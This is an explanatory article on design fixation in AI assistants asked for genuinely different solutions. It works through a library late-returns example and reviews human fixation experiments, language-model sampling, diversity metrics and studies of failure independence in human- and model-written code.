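# Design fixation in AI assistants asked for genuinely different solutions

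## Asking an assistant for a different solution

Design fixation means staying close to a known or shown solution, often without noticing, when the task is to find new ones. Researchers first described it in human designers. It is now also a concern with AI assistants, conversational programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that run on large language models, because people routinely bring them a plan and ask what else they could do. The reply may contain real alternatives, but it may also repeat the user's plan several times with the details changed, or offer a few proposals so weak that the plan looks good beside them.

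### The library and its six options

Here is a constructed example. Too many of a public library's books come back late. The librarian plans to text borrowers a reminder, describes this plan to an assistant, and asks for genuinely different solutions. Six options come back (an option is anything the assistant proposes in reply, whatever its worth):

- **(A)** Send the reminder by email instead of text.
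- **(B)** Send two texts instead of one.
- **(C)** Renew each loan automatically unless someone has reserved the book.
- **(D)** Put return boxes at railway stations.
- **(E)** Suspend a borrower's card after one late return. The assistant adds that this would anger borrowers, punish a single slip and make work for the staff, and offers no point in its favour.
- **(F)** Buy more copies of the titles in demand.

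The options are best sorted by mechanism, the means by which a solution affects the problem. The user's solution is the one already in the conversation when the librarian asks for others. Here it is a text reminder, which helps borrowers remember the due date. Options A and B also work by helping borrowers remember. Each is a variant, an option that keeps the mechanism of the user's solution but changes a part of it, such as a tool or a setting. Variants tend to fail in the same cases. A borrower who knows the due date but can't reach the library before closing time will be late whether the library sends one text, two texts or an email.

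That borrower might use a return box at the station, so D does something no reminder can. C also works without a reminder, by moving the due date. Libraries do this already. Allen, answering a question for the Austin Public Library, explains that its system renews a physical item for three more weeks, up to twice, unless another customer has placed a hold on it or the borrower owes more than $25 in fees.

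F is the odd one, since it doesn't bring a single book back sooner. It answers another description of the problem, in which the trouble is that readers wait too long for popular books. If the librarian started worrying about lateness because of complaints from the queue, F may be the best thing on the list. If the worry came from an audit of missing stock, F is no help. C, D and F all count as alternatives: an alternative works by another mechanism, or solves the problem under another description, and the user could reasonably choose it. (Difference comes in levels, and one could argue that C belongs partly with F, because a renewed book stays out just as long as a late one.)

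E is a strawman option, which means that it differs from the user's solution but is so poorly designed or described that nobody would choose it. It works by deterrence, which is as different from a text message as a return box is, so someone who only counted mechanisms would give the assistant credit for it. But suspending borrowers after one late return is harsh, and the assistant lists only drawbacks. A suspension that starts after the third overdue notice and ends when the book comes back would be an alternative if the assistant also gave a fair account of what it would achieve. The term "strawman option" doesn't imply any motive behind the option.

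If the reply had contained only A, B and E, the librarian would have had three options with no meaningful difference between them, and would probably have gone back to the text message more confident because they seemed to have considered alternatives.

Variants can still be good answers. If the library has already paid for a texting service and wants to get more out of it, A and B are useful and F is a distraction. Variants are also easier to try; the librarian could test B this week, while D needs a budget and an agreement with the railway. Engineers treat both kinds of work as equally normal. McGill University's *Types of Engineering Design* lists original design, which generates an original concept for a specific need, separately from redesign, which improves an existing design. A and B are wrong here only because the librarian asked for different solutions and got redesigns of the text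 message.

### How a language model produces the list

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Engineers call these pieces tokens; a token is a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for". In their simplified example the model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The software draws one word according to these odds, say "all", adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Now "the" has a probability of .77. The reply grows in this way, one token at a time, and in symbols each token $w_i$ comes from

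$$P(w_i \mid w_{<i}),$$

where $w_{<i}$ stands for everything that precedes it.

"Everything" here means the whole conversation: the system prompt, which is instructions the software silently places before the user's words, and all that the user and the assistant have written since. When the model produces the first word of option A, its input includes the librarian's sentence about text messages. By the time it gets to option B, its input also includes all of option A. The only way to stop this is to delete the text or start a new conversation.

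Seeing the plan can make the model's options either more or less like it. The conversation also contains the words "genuinely different", and the model needs to see the plan to steer away from it. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) hypothesize that models may be better than people at disregarding an example on request, because people find it hard to put one out of their minds, whereas developers train models to follow instructions. Experiments are needed to determine whether the plan or the instruction has more influence in a given case.

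**Temperature** sets how random each draw is. The model first gives every token a score $u_i$. The software divides the scores by the temperature $\tau$ and turns the results into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

At $\tau = 1$, the example's scores give the probabilities above, with "all" at .44. At 0.5 the same word rises to .59, and at 0.1 to .95, so the model produces nearly the same text each time. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely, between .23 and .27. Raising $\tau$ also makes unlikely words more likely. A vocabulary contains many such words, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that even ordinary sampling at $\tau = 1$ picks them often enough to produce weird sentences.

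Raising the temperature is a fairly blunt way to vary a dull list of options, because it acts on the choice of the next token rather than the choice of idea. One unlikely word at the start of an option, such as "Renew" where "Send" was likelier, can lead to a different mechanism, while a dozen unlikely words later in the option may only change the phrasing of yet another reminder.

Users of the newest models can't change the temperature anyway. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before it answers, and nobody can turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to leave temperature out, and thinking is always on. This reasoning is text that the model generates before the reply. In principle, a model could use it to consider a dozen solutions and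 discard the reminders before replying to the librarian. It could equally consider only reminders, because the plan is also in the input while the model reasons.

Training makes some replies more likely than others. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in enormous collections of text. **Post-training** then makes the model follow instructions and suit human preferences. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the change with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, answers George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops.

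Lambert divides post-training into three methods. Instruction tuning trains the model to reproduce good responses to example requests, token by token. Preference tuning works on whole responses. Usually, people compare replies to the same request and choose the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Further training makes the first model more likely to produce replies that the second model scores highly. The most recent method is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

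Preference tuning probably matters most in the librarian's case. No program can check whether a return box is a good idea, so training relies on raters' preferences, and raters judge a list as a whole. A clear, friendly list that treats the user's plan with respect could win the comparison whether it contains four mechanisms or one. The procedure rewards a difference in mechanism only if the raters happened to look for it. This argument from how the training works doesn't show how large the effect is in any actual model.

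### Three causes of the same poor list

The assistant might suggest that the librarian try an email, a second text, a phone call and a printed slip inside the book. All four are reminders, and at least three different causes could explain why it suggested nothing else.

The librarian mentioned a message to borrowers, and the assistant suggested messages to borrowers. The librarian's solution may have influenced the options. Psychologists call this type of effect anchoring, where seeing a value or example beforehand shifts an answer compared with answers given without it.

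Alternatively, the pull may have come from the assistant's own earlier ideas. The email came first, and the phone call and printed slip followed from it. Deng and colleagues trace this effect to the generation step, where each idea becomes part of the input for the next. In their fitness-product example, an early idea for a smart device with progress tracking could lead to many later ideas that combine sensors with feedback or analytics. On this account, the list could have been just as narrowly focused on return boxes if a return box had come first.

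The remaining candidate is homogeneity, the tendency of a model's answers to one request to resemble each other even when nobody shows it an example. Perhaps this model suggests reminders to everybody who mentions late books. Deng and colleagues explain the tendency by contrasting a model with a crowd of people, each of whom has limited and distinctive knowledge. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might think of a hiking app that follows the migration season, and a software engineer who prefers sitting down might think of turning workouts into a game. A model learns one distribution from everyone's combined text, and post-training then fits it to preferences pooled across many raters, so each new conversation draws on the same distribution.

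The causes call for different remedies. If the plan is to blame, the librarian can ask again without mentioning it. If the earlier options are to blame, a new conversation for each option might help, though against homogeneity neither step would do much. But the list of four reminders looks identical in all three cases, and no amount of rereading it will settle which one applies. (Asking the assistant why it suggested reminders only produces more text, under all the same influences.)

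A control condition, the same task without the factor under study, can settle this. To test the effect of the user's solution, an experimenter gives the assistant the library's problem in many new conversations, half with the texting plan and half without. Many are needed because the random draw makes single lists vary. Suppose reminders fill four of six places with the plan. If they also fill four without it, the plan has added no reminders, and homogeneity becomes the more likely explanation. If they fill only one without it, the plan accounts for the other three.

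Even this simple comparison has two problems. Without the plan, a text message is a possible answer and may be one of the six solutions, so counting mechanisms works better than counting particular ideas. Asking for "genuinely different" solutions also makes little sense when there is no plan for them to differ from. The experimenter could instead ask for six solutions that differ from each other, both with and without the plan, but that is not quite what the librarian asked.

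Another comparison tests the effect of the assistant's own earlier ideas. The experimenter collects six options from one conversation and one option from each of six separate conversations, including the plan in all of the conversations or in none. If the single conversation covers fewer mechanisms, its earlier options have narrowed the later ones. It could also cover more, because a model that has already written "email" can avoid repeating it, while six separate conversations may all produce the email.

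When experimenters have hundreds of lists to compare, they often use embeddings to score similarity automatically. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* describes an embedding as a list of numbers that represents a text. Related texts have embeddings that are a small distance apart.

Homogeneity is measured by comparing lists from separate conversations in which nobody has shown the assistant a plan. Some problems have so few sensible solutions that any competent group of advisers would repeat itself, so the assistant's lists need to be compared with those of people given the same task. Deng and colleagues insist that the task be the same, down to the instructions, and complain that earlier comparisons often gave the model special help that the human participants never received. A prompt that widens the model's list might also widen a person's, and testing this requires giving the prompt to both.

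## Design fixation in human designers

People who see an example before a design task also tend to stay close to it. Researchers have measured this tendency since 1991, and most of their experiments use a control condition like the one proposed for the librarian.

### Water jars, a candle and a bicycle rack

Psychologists had already described two other ways of getting stuck. One is the Einstellung effect, in which a method that has worked before keeps a person from noticing a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 by asking people to measure out water using jars of fixed sizes. To get 100 units from jars that hold 21, 127 and 3, you fill the big jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several practice problems with the same method, people had to get 18 units from jars of 15, 39 and 3. The method still works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but so does adding 15 and 3. Most people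 who had practised kept using the longer method, while nearly everyone without practice added 15 and 3.

Functional fixedness concerns objects, and the classic case is Karl Duncker's candle problem, which Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) describe in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*. People get a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and must fix the candle to a vertical screen so that no wax drips on the table. The box can serve as a platform for the candle. Adults who received the box full of tacks didn't think of this on their own, because the box was already in use as a container.

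Design fixation grew out of this work, as *Where next for fixation* (2017) recounts. It differs in that the obstacle is a particular solution and the task has many acceptable answers. If the librarian proposes a text message because text messages solved the library's last three problems, that is Einstellung. If the staff can only see a return box as a place to take books in, when it could also hand out reserved ones, that is functional fixedness. If somebody mentions texting and every later proposal is some kind of message, that is design fixation.

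The term "design fixation" comes from David Jansson and Steven Smith, who in 1991 defined it as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer produces. They gave student designers, working alone, one of three briefs: a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people, or a disposable coffee cup that doesn't spill. Some students also got a picture of an existing solution. The pictured solutions had flaws, some of which violated the brief.

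导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), an outline of the study on a Chinese mind-mapping site, lists what the scorers counted. For the bicycle rack, they counted each student's total designs, then those that mounted the bicycle on top of the car, those with suction cups and those with tyre railings. For the coffee cup, they counted designs with a straw, designs with a mouthpiece and designs that would leak. The measuring-cup experiment had 31 students from a senior course in mechanical engineering design, 15 without the picture and 16 with it. Another experiment had 13 professional engineers from the structural design department of a large company in Fort Worth.

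The students who saw an example tended to produce a narrower range of solutions and to reuse the example's features, including ones that defeated the purpose of the brief. Jansson and Smith concluded that the professionals fixated too, though thirteen people is a small sample for generalizing about a profession.

The flaws are the cleverest part of the experiment because they help distinguish blind copying from deliberate choice. A student who copies a sensible feature may have judged it to be sensible, but copying a leak into a cup that mustn't spill is much harder to justify.

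The effect was less general than the first experiments suggested. Purcell, Williams and Gero repeated the test in *Fixation Effects* (1993) with designers from several disciplines and added another example picture. They found clear fixation when both the discipline and the picture matched the original study, but no effect in other disciplines or with the new picture. One explanation they discuss is that an example causes fixation only if it uses principles familiar from the designer's training.

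That explanation predicts that people with no design training should hardly fixate. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, tested this on 89 Temple University undergraduates with the bicycle rack and the coffee cup, and the undergraduates also fixated. So fixation doesn't require expertise, but this result doesn't explain why Purcell and colleagues' other designers didn't fixate.

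### Professors who study design

*A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design* (Linsey, Tseng and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment on people attending a workshop about how designers think. Most were engineering faculty, and many taught design or did research on it, so they ought to have been the least prone to fixation.

Participants had 45 minutes to design a device that shells peanuts quickly without electricity, for use in places such as Haiti and West Africa. The organisers offered a prize for the largest number of solutions. The nine people in the control group got only the brief. The twelve people in the fixation group also saw an example, a press with a petrol engine that crushes the shells. The example was deliberately poor. It was expensive, complicated, likely to damage the nuts, and unable to separate them from the broken shells. The ten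 people in the defixation group saw the same press along with materials meant to reduce its influence: a short description of what the device must do, some analogies, a list of energy sources and a rough calculation.

The scorers broke the press down into eight ideas and checked each participant's designs for them. A participant who used four of the eight at least once scored 50%. To test the scoring, a second rater rescored some of the participants, and the two sets of feature counts correlated at 0.97.

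The table gives the main comparisons. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Researchers conventionally accept a result when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Press only, against no example | Press only, against press plus materials |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct ideas | Fewer (p < 0.02) | No significant difference |
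| Share of the press's eight ideas reused | Higher (p = 0.02) | Higher (p = 0.08) |
| Share of designs with a petrol engine | Higher (p = 0.05 across all three groups) | Higher (p < 0.08) |
| Number of energy sources | No significant difference | Fewer (p = 0.09) |

The press changed what these professors designed. Those who saw it had fewer ideas than the control group and took more of them from the press, although all of them had the training to recognize its flaws. The control group also came up with some of the eight ideas without seeing them, since a few are good ways to shell a peanut. Without that group, a scorer would have attributed every such match to fixation.

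The evidence for the remedy is weaker than Linsey and colleagues make it sound. They write of a very strong positive effect, but none of the direct comparisons between the two groups that saw the press falls below 0.05. The materials also included a list of energy sources, and the number of energy sources was one of the scores. Many of the analogies in the defixation group came straight from the supplied keywords. Perhaps the materials freed people from the press, or perhaps they gave them more things to copy. (For a designer who needs ideas, the second isn't a bad outcome.)

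Afterwards the participants rated the influence of the press. Both groups that had seen it said it had influenced them. Those who had seen only the press tended to think the influence was good, and those who also had the materials weren't sure, though the difference between the groups wasn't significant. Linsey and colleagues conclude that designers can't judge such effects on themselves and that researchers shouldn't rely on designers' opinions.

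This complicates the idea that fixation goes unnoticed. The professors noticed the influence but apparently missed the harm it did. Whether it did any harm is also uncertain, because the experiment measured the number and variety of ideas and how much people copied, but not how good the designs were. If the press led someone to draw fewer but better shellers, they would have been right to call it helpful.

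### A designer's own first idea

A designer's own first idea may work like an example, so the control groups in these experiments, which are meant to represent designers who aren't fixated, may be fixated too. *Design Fixation from Initial Examples* (Leahy, Daly and colleagues, 2020) reports a large experiment that tested this with beginning engineers. Half the students saw an example solution, and the other half saw none and first produced a design of their own. Everyone then brainstormed alone for 30 minutes, and the researchers scored how closely each student's later concepts followed the example or the student's own first design.

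On this measure the control group was more fixated, because its students stayed closer to the starting point they had invented than the other students stayed to the example.

This comparison is hard to interpret because the example came from someone else, while the students came up with their first concepts themselves. A student who likes levers will draw a lever first and more levers afterwards, even if the first drawing has no influence on the rest. To separate influence from taste, an experimenter could give students a classmate's first concept and compare how closely they follow it with how closely the classmate does. The assistant's list of four reminders was ambiguous in the same way.

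Leahy and colleagues then gave the students another 30 minutes with Design Heuristics, a set of prompts for varying a design. Fixation fell in both groups. Since both groups used the prompts, some of the fall may have come from running out of obvious ideas. This is plausible because participants in an experiment by Agogué and colleagues produced more original solutions at the end than at the start, without being given any prompts in between.

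Given this result, the comparison between people who saw an example and people who didn't is still valid, but it measures only how much the example draws people toward it. People in the control group may be just as fixated, each on a different idea.

### Why people copy, and whether warnings help

One proposed cause is that the example's features come to mind first and make others harder to think of. Agogué and colleagues expect people to produce whatever is easiest to retrieve from memory, and an example makes some knowledge even easier to retrieve. Similarly, seeing the tack box full of tacks brings its ordinary use to mind and blocks the unusual one. On this account, a designer could know that the example is a hindrance and still have trouble thinking of alternatives.

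Another proposed cause is unconscious borrowing, in which a person remembers an idea from an example but forgets where it came from, so the idea feels new. Linsey and colleagues cite experiments by Thomas Ward and co-workers in which participants were told to avoid solutions similar to the examples. Their solutions were not significantly less similar to the examples than those of people who had no such instruction. If they had been copying on purpose because they took the examples as a hint about what the experimenter wanted, the instruction should have stopped them.

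Seeing an example might reduce the number of ideas people produce without causing a mental block. *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, a study of sixteen senior mechanical engineering students, compares two explanations, unconscious conformity and what its subtitle calls sampling probability. Suppose that people draw ideas from a limited pool in which some are much likelier than others. If an example shows a likely idea, the designer has one fewer easy idea to write down, so the list gets shorter. This could explain some of the lost ideas in experiments like Linsey and colleagues', but it hardly explains the petrol engines, which became more frequent after people had seen one.

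The right remedy for fixation depends on its cause. If people borrow from an example without knowing it, a warning can do little, because they can't avoid a source they don't recognise. A warning should work well if people follow the example simply because it is there and looks official.

The evidence on warnings is mixed. Luchins found that after he had people write "Don't be blind" on their papers, more than half of them used the simplest solution on the remaining water-jar problems. But Jansson and Smith's designers followed their examples despite instructions. Agogué and colleagues describe an experiment in which Smith, Ward and Schumacher asked people to draw animals from another planet. Those who had seen examples that shared elements such as antennae put the same elements in their own drawings, despite an explicit warning.

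The best evidence that warnings can work comes from Chrysikou and Weisberg's undergraduates. A control group got the standard instructions. A fixation group also got a problematic example, with a description of its elements. A third group got the example and an instruction not to reproduce its problematic elements. The researchers used five measures:

- direct physical similarity to the example
- reproduction of its elements
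- similarity by analogy
- flaws that the experimenter had pointed out
- other flaws that the participants could have found for themselves

The fixation group copied more than either of the other groups across the five measures, and the instruction eliminated the effect. The participants had been thinking aloud, which might have made them more careful than usual. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005), in *Following the wrong footsteps*, therefore added an experiment with 60 people who worked in silence, and the instruction helped them too. The later article concludes more cautiously that such instructions can reduce fixation. It also notes that participants consulted the problem instructions but tended to follow the example anyway, even where it was inappropriate.

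Teaching people about design fixation may also help. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods*, gave Jansson and Smith's three problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teams that had been taught about design fixation and its effects copied fewer elements than the control teams (p = 0.025), though with so few teams, one or two unusual ones could have strongly affected the result.

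The disagreement may be partly due to how specific the warnings were. Chrysikou and Weisberg identified particular elements to avoid, which a person can check a drawing for. Ward's participants were told only to avoid similarity, and had to decide for themselves what counted as similar. The librarian's request for "genuinely different" solutions is similarly vague. But specificity doesn't explain every result, since "Don't be blind" is a very vague warning and it still helped.

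### Examples that help

There is also good evidence that examples can make people more inventive. Agogué and colleagues mention an experiment by Dugosh and Paulus in which people came up with more unique ideas in a brainstorming session after reading a list of eight ideas. To find out which examples help, Agogué and colleagues used a task involving a hen's egg.

The task is to stop an egg from breaking when it is dropped from ten metres. Without seeing an example, 28 psychology students spent ten minutes listing original solutions. Of their answers, 33% damped the shock, 26% protected the egg and 22% slowed its fall, so three approaches made up 81% of the total. Only 4% used a living creature, and 3% changed the properties of the egg itself. Even without an example, people's solutions cluster around a few approaches, which is the human counterpart of homogeneity in a model.

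The main experiment had 132 students in five groups. The control group saw no example. One group read that the most common solution is to slow the fall with a parachute. Two others each read about an uncommon solution, either training an eagle to catch the egg or freezing the egg before the drop. The last group read about both the parachute and the eagle. The researchers scored rarer answers as more original.

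The parachute example made people less original than the control group (p < 0.005). The eagle and frozen egg examples seemed to make them more original (p = 0.07), but this benefit is less well established than the harm from the parachute. Students who read about both the parachute and the eagle were more original than those who read only about the parachute, and not detectably different from those who read only an uncommon example. The journal version, *The impacts of examples on creative design* (Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues, 2013), also reports less original solutions after the common kind of example than after the uncommon kind.

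The parachute was labelled "the most often proposed solution" and the eagle "one possible solution", so part of the effect may have come from the labels. Students might have taken the first phrase as a recommendation, or as a sign that the good ideas were already taken. Rarity is also a lenient measure, because some ideas, such as training an eagle, are rare because they are impractical. A list of such ideas could score very well without containing anything that a person who needed to protect an egg would choose.

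Whether an example is common also depends on who sees it. In *Fixation effect in creative ideas generation*, Cassotti, Camarda and colleagues (2016) gave the egg task to schoolchildren and adults. The same example constrained the adults but made the children more creative, possibly because it repeated what the adults would have thought of anyway and was new to the children.

An example's effect depends on how far it is from the problem and when the designer sees it, as well as how common it is. Linsey and colleagues describe earlier work by Tseng and co-authors in which hints that obviously resembled the problem could affect the designs even when given before work began. Relevant hints from a remote field had an effect only after people had started on the problem. A remote example given with the brief may therefore neither help nor harm the designs.

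Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan's meta-analysis *Fixation or inspiration?* (2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to them and covered fewer categories of ideas. Both findings agree with Jansson and Smith. But people who saw examples also had more novel ideas on average, and solutions that copied more from the examples tended to be of higher quality. The gains in novelty and quality were larger when people saw fewer examples and when the examples were less common. Sio and colleagues suggest that a single uncommon example leads people to search one remote part of the problem in depth instead of moving between different parts.

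The link between copying and quality depends on how good the examples were. Designers who copy a decent design get a decent design, but copying Jansson and Smith's leaky cup would presumably not have raised anyone's score.

A narrower and deeper search can be what a designer needs. It is less useful to somebody who has asked for different solutions, because they want more categories of solution and examples reduce that number. In the library case, six ingenious and detailed reminders might do well on novelty and quality, but the librarian would still have only one mechanism.

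### The same experiment with an assistant

The comparison proposed for the librarian, the same brief with and without the plan, can borrow its scoring from the experiments on people. Before reading any replies, the experimenter lists the features of the example. If the example has $n$ features and a reply uses $k$ of them at least once, the reply scores $f = k/n$, and the pull of the example is the difference between the averages:

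$$\Delta = \bar f_{\text{with}} - \bar f_{\text{without}}$$

Some of the features should be flaws. For the library, the plan might text borrowers at nine in the evening on the due date, when the library has already closed. An assistant that has never seen this plan is unlikely to pick that hour. If its emails and phone calls also go out at nine, it has copied a choice that nothing about the problem justifies.

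Chrysikou and Weisberg's third group is also worth keeping. Researchers who followed Jansson and Smith mostly asked for as many solutions as possible, which makes sense with or without an example. The experimenter can use this neutral request both with and without the plan, then add a third set of conversations with the plan and an instruction to depart from it. Comparing the two sets that contain the plan shows the effect of the instruction.

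The example should vary too, since a parachute and an eagle had different effects on the same kind of student. Texting is an obvious idea for the library problem, as the parachute was for the students' problem. Many assistants will suggest texting without being shown it, so scores without the example plan will already be high, and the plan can't raise them much. An odd plan, such as having schoolchildren collect overdue books on their way home, leaves more room for scores to rise and makes copying easier to spot.

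Linsey and colleagues had 31 people, but an experimenter can run hundreds of conversations with an AI assistant in an afternoon, so chance is much less of a problem. However, hundreds of conversations with one model, unlike a study of hundreds of designers, give a precise answer only about that model. To learn about assistants in general, the experimenter has to repeat the test on other models.

Counting shared features can miss a copied mechanism, as the peanut shellers suggest. A phone call at noon uses neither the text message nor the bad hour from the librarian's plan, so it scores low for copying, but it is still a reminder. Evaluators therefore need to judge separately whether the mechanism is the same.

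## What makes a solution genuinely different

To say how far apart two solutions are, a scorer has to compare them at more than one level.

### Levels of difference

Engineers often use a tree to judge how different solutions are. Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith (2003), in *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness*, group a designer's ideas by how each one performs a function the device needs. The tree splits ideas first by physical principle, which is the largest difference, then by working principle, then by embodiment (the form the design takes), and last by details such as a dimension, which are the smallest differences. In one of their examples, two students each drew six machines for collecting golf balls. One student's machines all picked up the balls with some kind of shovel and differed only in detail, while the other's used four physical principles.

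For a library service, which has no physical principle, the mechanism can go at the top of the tree. Reminders act on the borrower's memory, renewals on the due date, and return boxes on the trip. One level down, a reminder can be a message that reaches borrowers wherever they are or a slip they find in the book. The next level is the channel (text, email or phone), and the lowest covers settings such as the hour and the number of messages. Option B, two texts instead of one, differs from the librarian's plan only in a setting. Option A, the email, differs in channel, and return boxes differ in mechanism. Option F, buying more copies, belongs in a separate tree because it addresses a different problem, readers waiting too long.

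Shah and colleagues turn the tree into a variety score. For a single function it is

$$V = \frac{10\,b_1 + 6\,b_2 + 3\,b_3 + 1\,b_4}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of ideas and $b_k$ is the number of branches at level $k$, counting from the top. A level at which the ideas don't split scores zero. (If the device has several functions, the evaluator scores each one and weights it by importance.) In the article's first example, eleven ideas have 2, 5, 6 and 4 branches at the four levels, which gives 72/11, or about 6.5.

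The table applies the score to two lists for the library. The first contains the four reminders: an email, a second text, a phone call, and a printed slip in the book. The second contains automatic renewal, return boxes at stations, a card suspension after the third overdue notice, and e-book loans that expire automatically.

| Level | Weight | Branches in the four reminders | Branches in the four alternatives |
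|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Way of working | 6 | 2 (message, slip) | 0 |
| Channel or tool | 3 | 3 (text, email, phone) | 0 |
| Setting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Variety score | | 21/4 = 5.25 | 40/4 = 10 |

The alternatives score higher, as they should, but 5.25 is high for a list with one mechanism. It also depends on how the evaluator classifies the printed slip. An evaluator who treats the slip as just another channel would put all four reminders side by side at the third level, and the score would drop to 12/4 = 3.

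Worse, the formula can give a higher score to a list with fewer mechanisms. Suppose the list keeps automatic renewal and the return boxes, but longer loans and a van that collects books from people's homes replace the other two alternatives. Two options now move the due date and two shorten the trip, so the list has two mechanisms instead of four. Its score is (2 × 10 + 4 × 6)/4 = 11, which is higher than before. Before the division by four, merging two mechanisms into one removes ten points, but the split one level down adds twelve. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee what Shah and colleagues assume, that a set scores highest when every idea has its own physical principle.

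Nelson, Wilson and colleagues proposed a new metric in *Refined metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness* because of flaws in this one. In *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity*, Sorensen, Ashworth and colleagues (2026) recount Nelson and colleagues' finding that a set with little variety could get a high score, and also object to dividing by the number of ideas. Adding a second return box, at a supermarket, to the list of four alternatives lowers its score from 10 to 42/5 = 8.4, although the librarian still has the original four. Sorensen and colleagues want a score that nobody can raise by discarding weak ideas.

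The variety score also doesn't measure quality. Option E, the suspension after a single late return, would earn the same ten points as the fairer suspension in the table. Shah and colleagues measure quality separately and see no sense in adding the two scores. Someone reading a list of six options would probably find the tree more useful than the score, because they only need to find the highest level at which the options differ.

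### Whether two solutions fail together

People also ask for a different solution as a fallback. For that purpose, two solutions are different if they wouldn't fail for the same reason. A tree of mechanisms is only a rough guide to this.

Software engineers have studied the question through N-version programming. Several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer counts. The hope is that the versions fail independently, so that

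$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails}).$$

Two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on one in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe a 1984 test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Of these, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of a million random inputs. But the programs failed together far more often than independence predicts, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen, since some parts of a problem are hard for everybody.

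Language models can write extra versions of a program with very little effort, so researchers are again asking whether diverse versions make software more reliable. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, had 14 models write programs in four languages for three contest problems, and compared them with thousands of programs that people had written before such models existed. They then paired programs and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same input.

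Their main measure is how many times more reliable pairs of programs are than single programs. If programs fail on one input in 10,000 and do so independently, pairing them should make failure 10,000 times rarer. On a problem called 3n+1, pairing made failure about 3,340 times rarer for model-written programs and 168 times rarer for human-written ones. For another problem, which asks whether one number divides the factorial of another, Almeida and colleagues report results at a failure rate of one in 100,000. Independent failures would give a factor of 100,000, but the factor was 119 for model pairs and 212 for human pairs. So the models' programs don't fail independently, and whether pairing helps them more than it helps people's programs depends on the problem.

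Pairs of one human-written and one model-written program usually did best, with an improvement of about 6,340 times on the 3n+1 problem and 407 times on the factorial problem. Pairing programs in dissimilar languages, such as C++ and Java, often helped too. A higher temperature made the models' failures overlap less on two of the three problems, but also produced fewer usable programs (1,964 instead of 3,723 on the factorial problem).

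On the remaining problem, the models failed often on nearly all of the 99 inputs. Almeida and colleagues suspect that many programs broke a requirement such as the exact layout of the output. If that's right, trying different algorithms would not have helped, since the programs would still have printed the answer wrongly.

The large ratios need some caution. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single fault can dominate once only the best programs remain. In one comparison, pairing human programs with those of small models gave an improvement of over 2.9 million times, but nearly all of it came from the human programs. The three problems are also old and well known, so the models may have seen solutions during training.

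Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, come closer to the librarian's request, because some of their prompts asked for unconventional or creative solutions. They used 12 models, 224 problems and five languages, and measured how far the overlap between two programs' failures exceeds what chance would produce. On their scale, independent programs score 0. The average pair scored 2.04. Two programs from different models scored 0.36 lower than two from the same model, but two programs from different kinds of prompt scored only 0.03 lower than two from the same kind. Asking for something unconventional barely changed which tests the programs failed. (Each program came from a separate request, so no model had an earlier solution to get away from, as an assistant has when a user shows it a plan.)

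They also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem about connections on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same cause: the programs relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Two solutions can therefore fail in different cases and still share a weakness, which someone who only compares test results would miss.

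A second solution can still help even if it shares a weakness with the first. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, which are models that write and test software with little supervision. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, against 115 expected. Many had made the same mistake. Instead of finding the smallest circle that contains three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut average failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times.

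### Cases that divide the two tests

The tree and the failure test often agree, as they do on a text and an email. The disagreements are more instructive.

Suppose a library already renews loans automatically, up to twice, and somebody proposes dropping the limit. In the tree this is a change of setting, the smallest kind of difference. But a book that nobody reserves could then never be late, and lost books could go unnoticed for years. The mechanism is the same but fails in different cases, so a scorer who filed the proposal under "variant" would miss a real choice.

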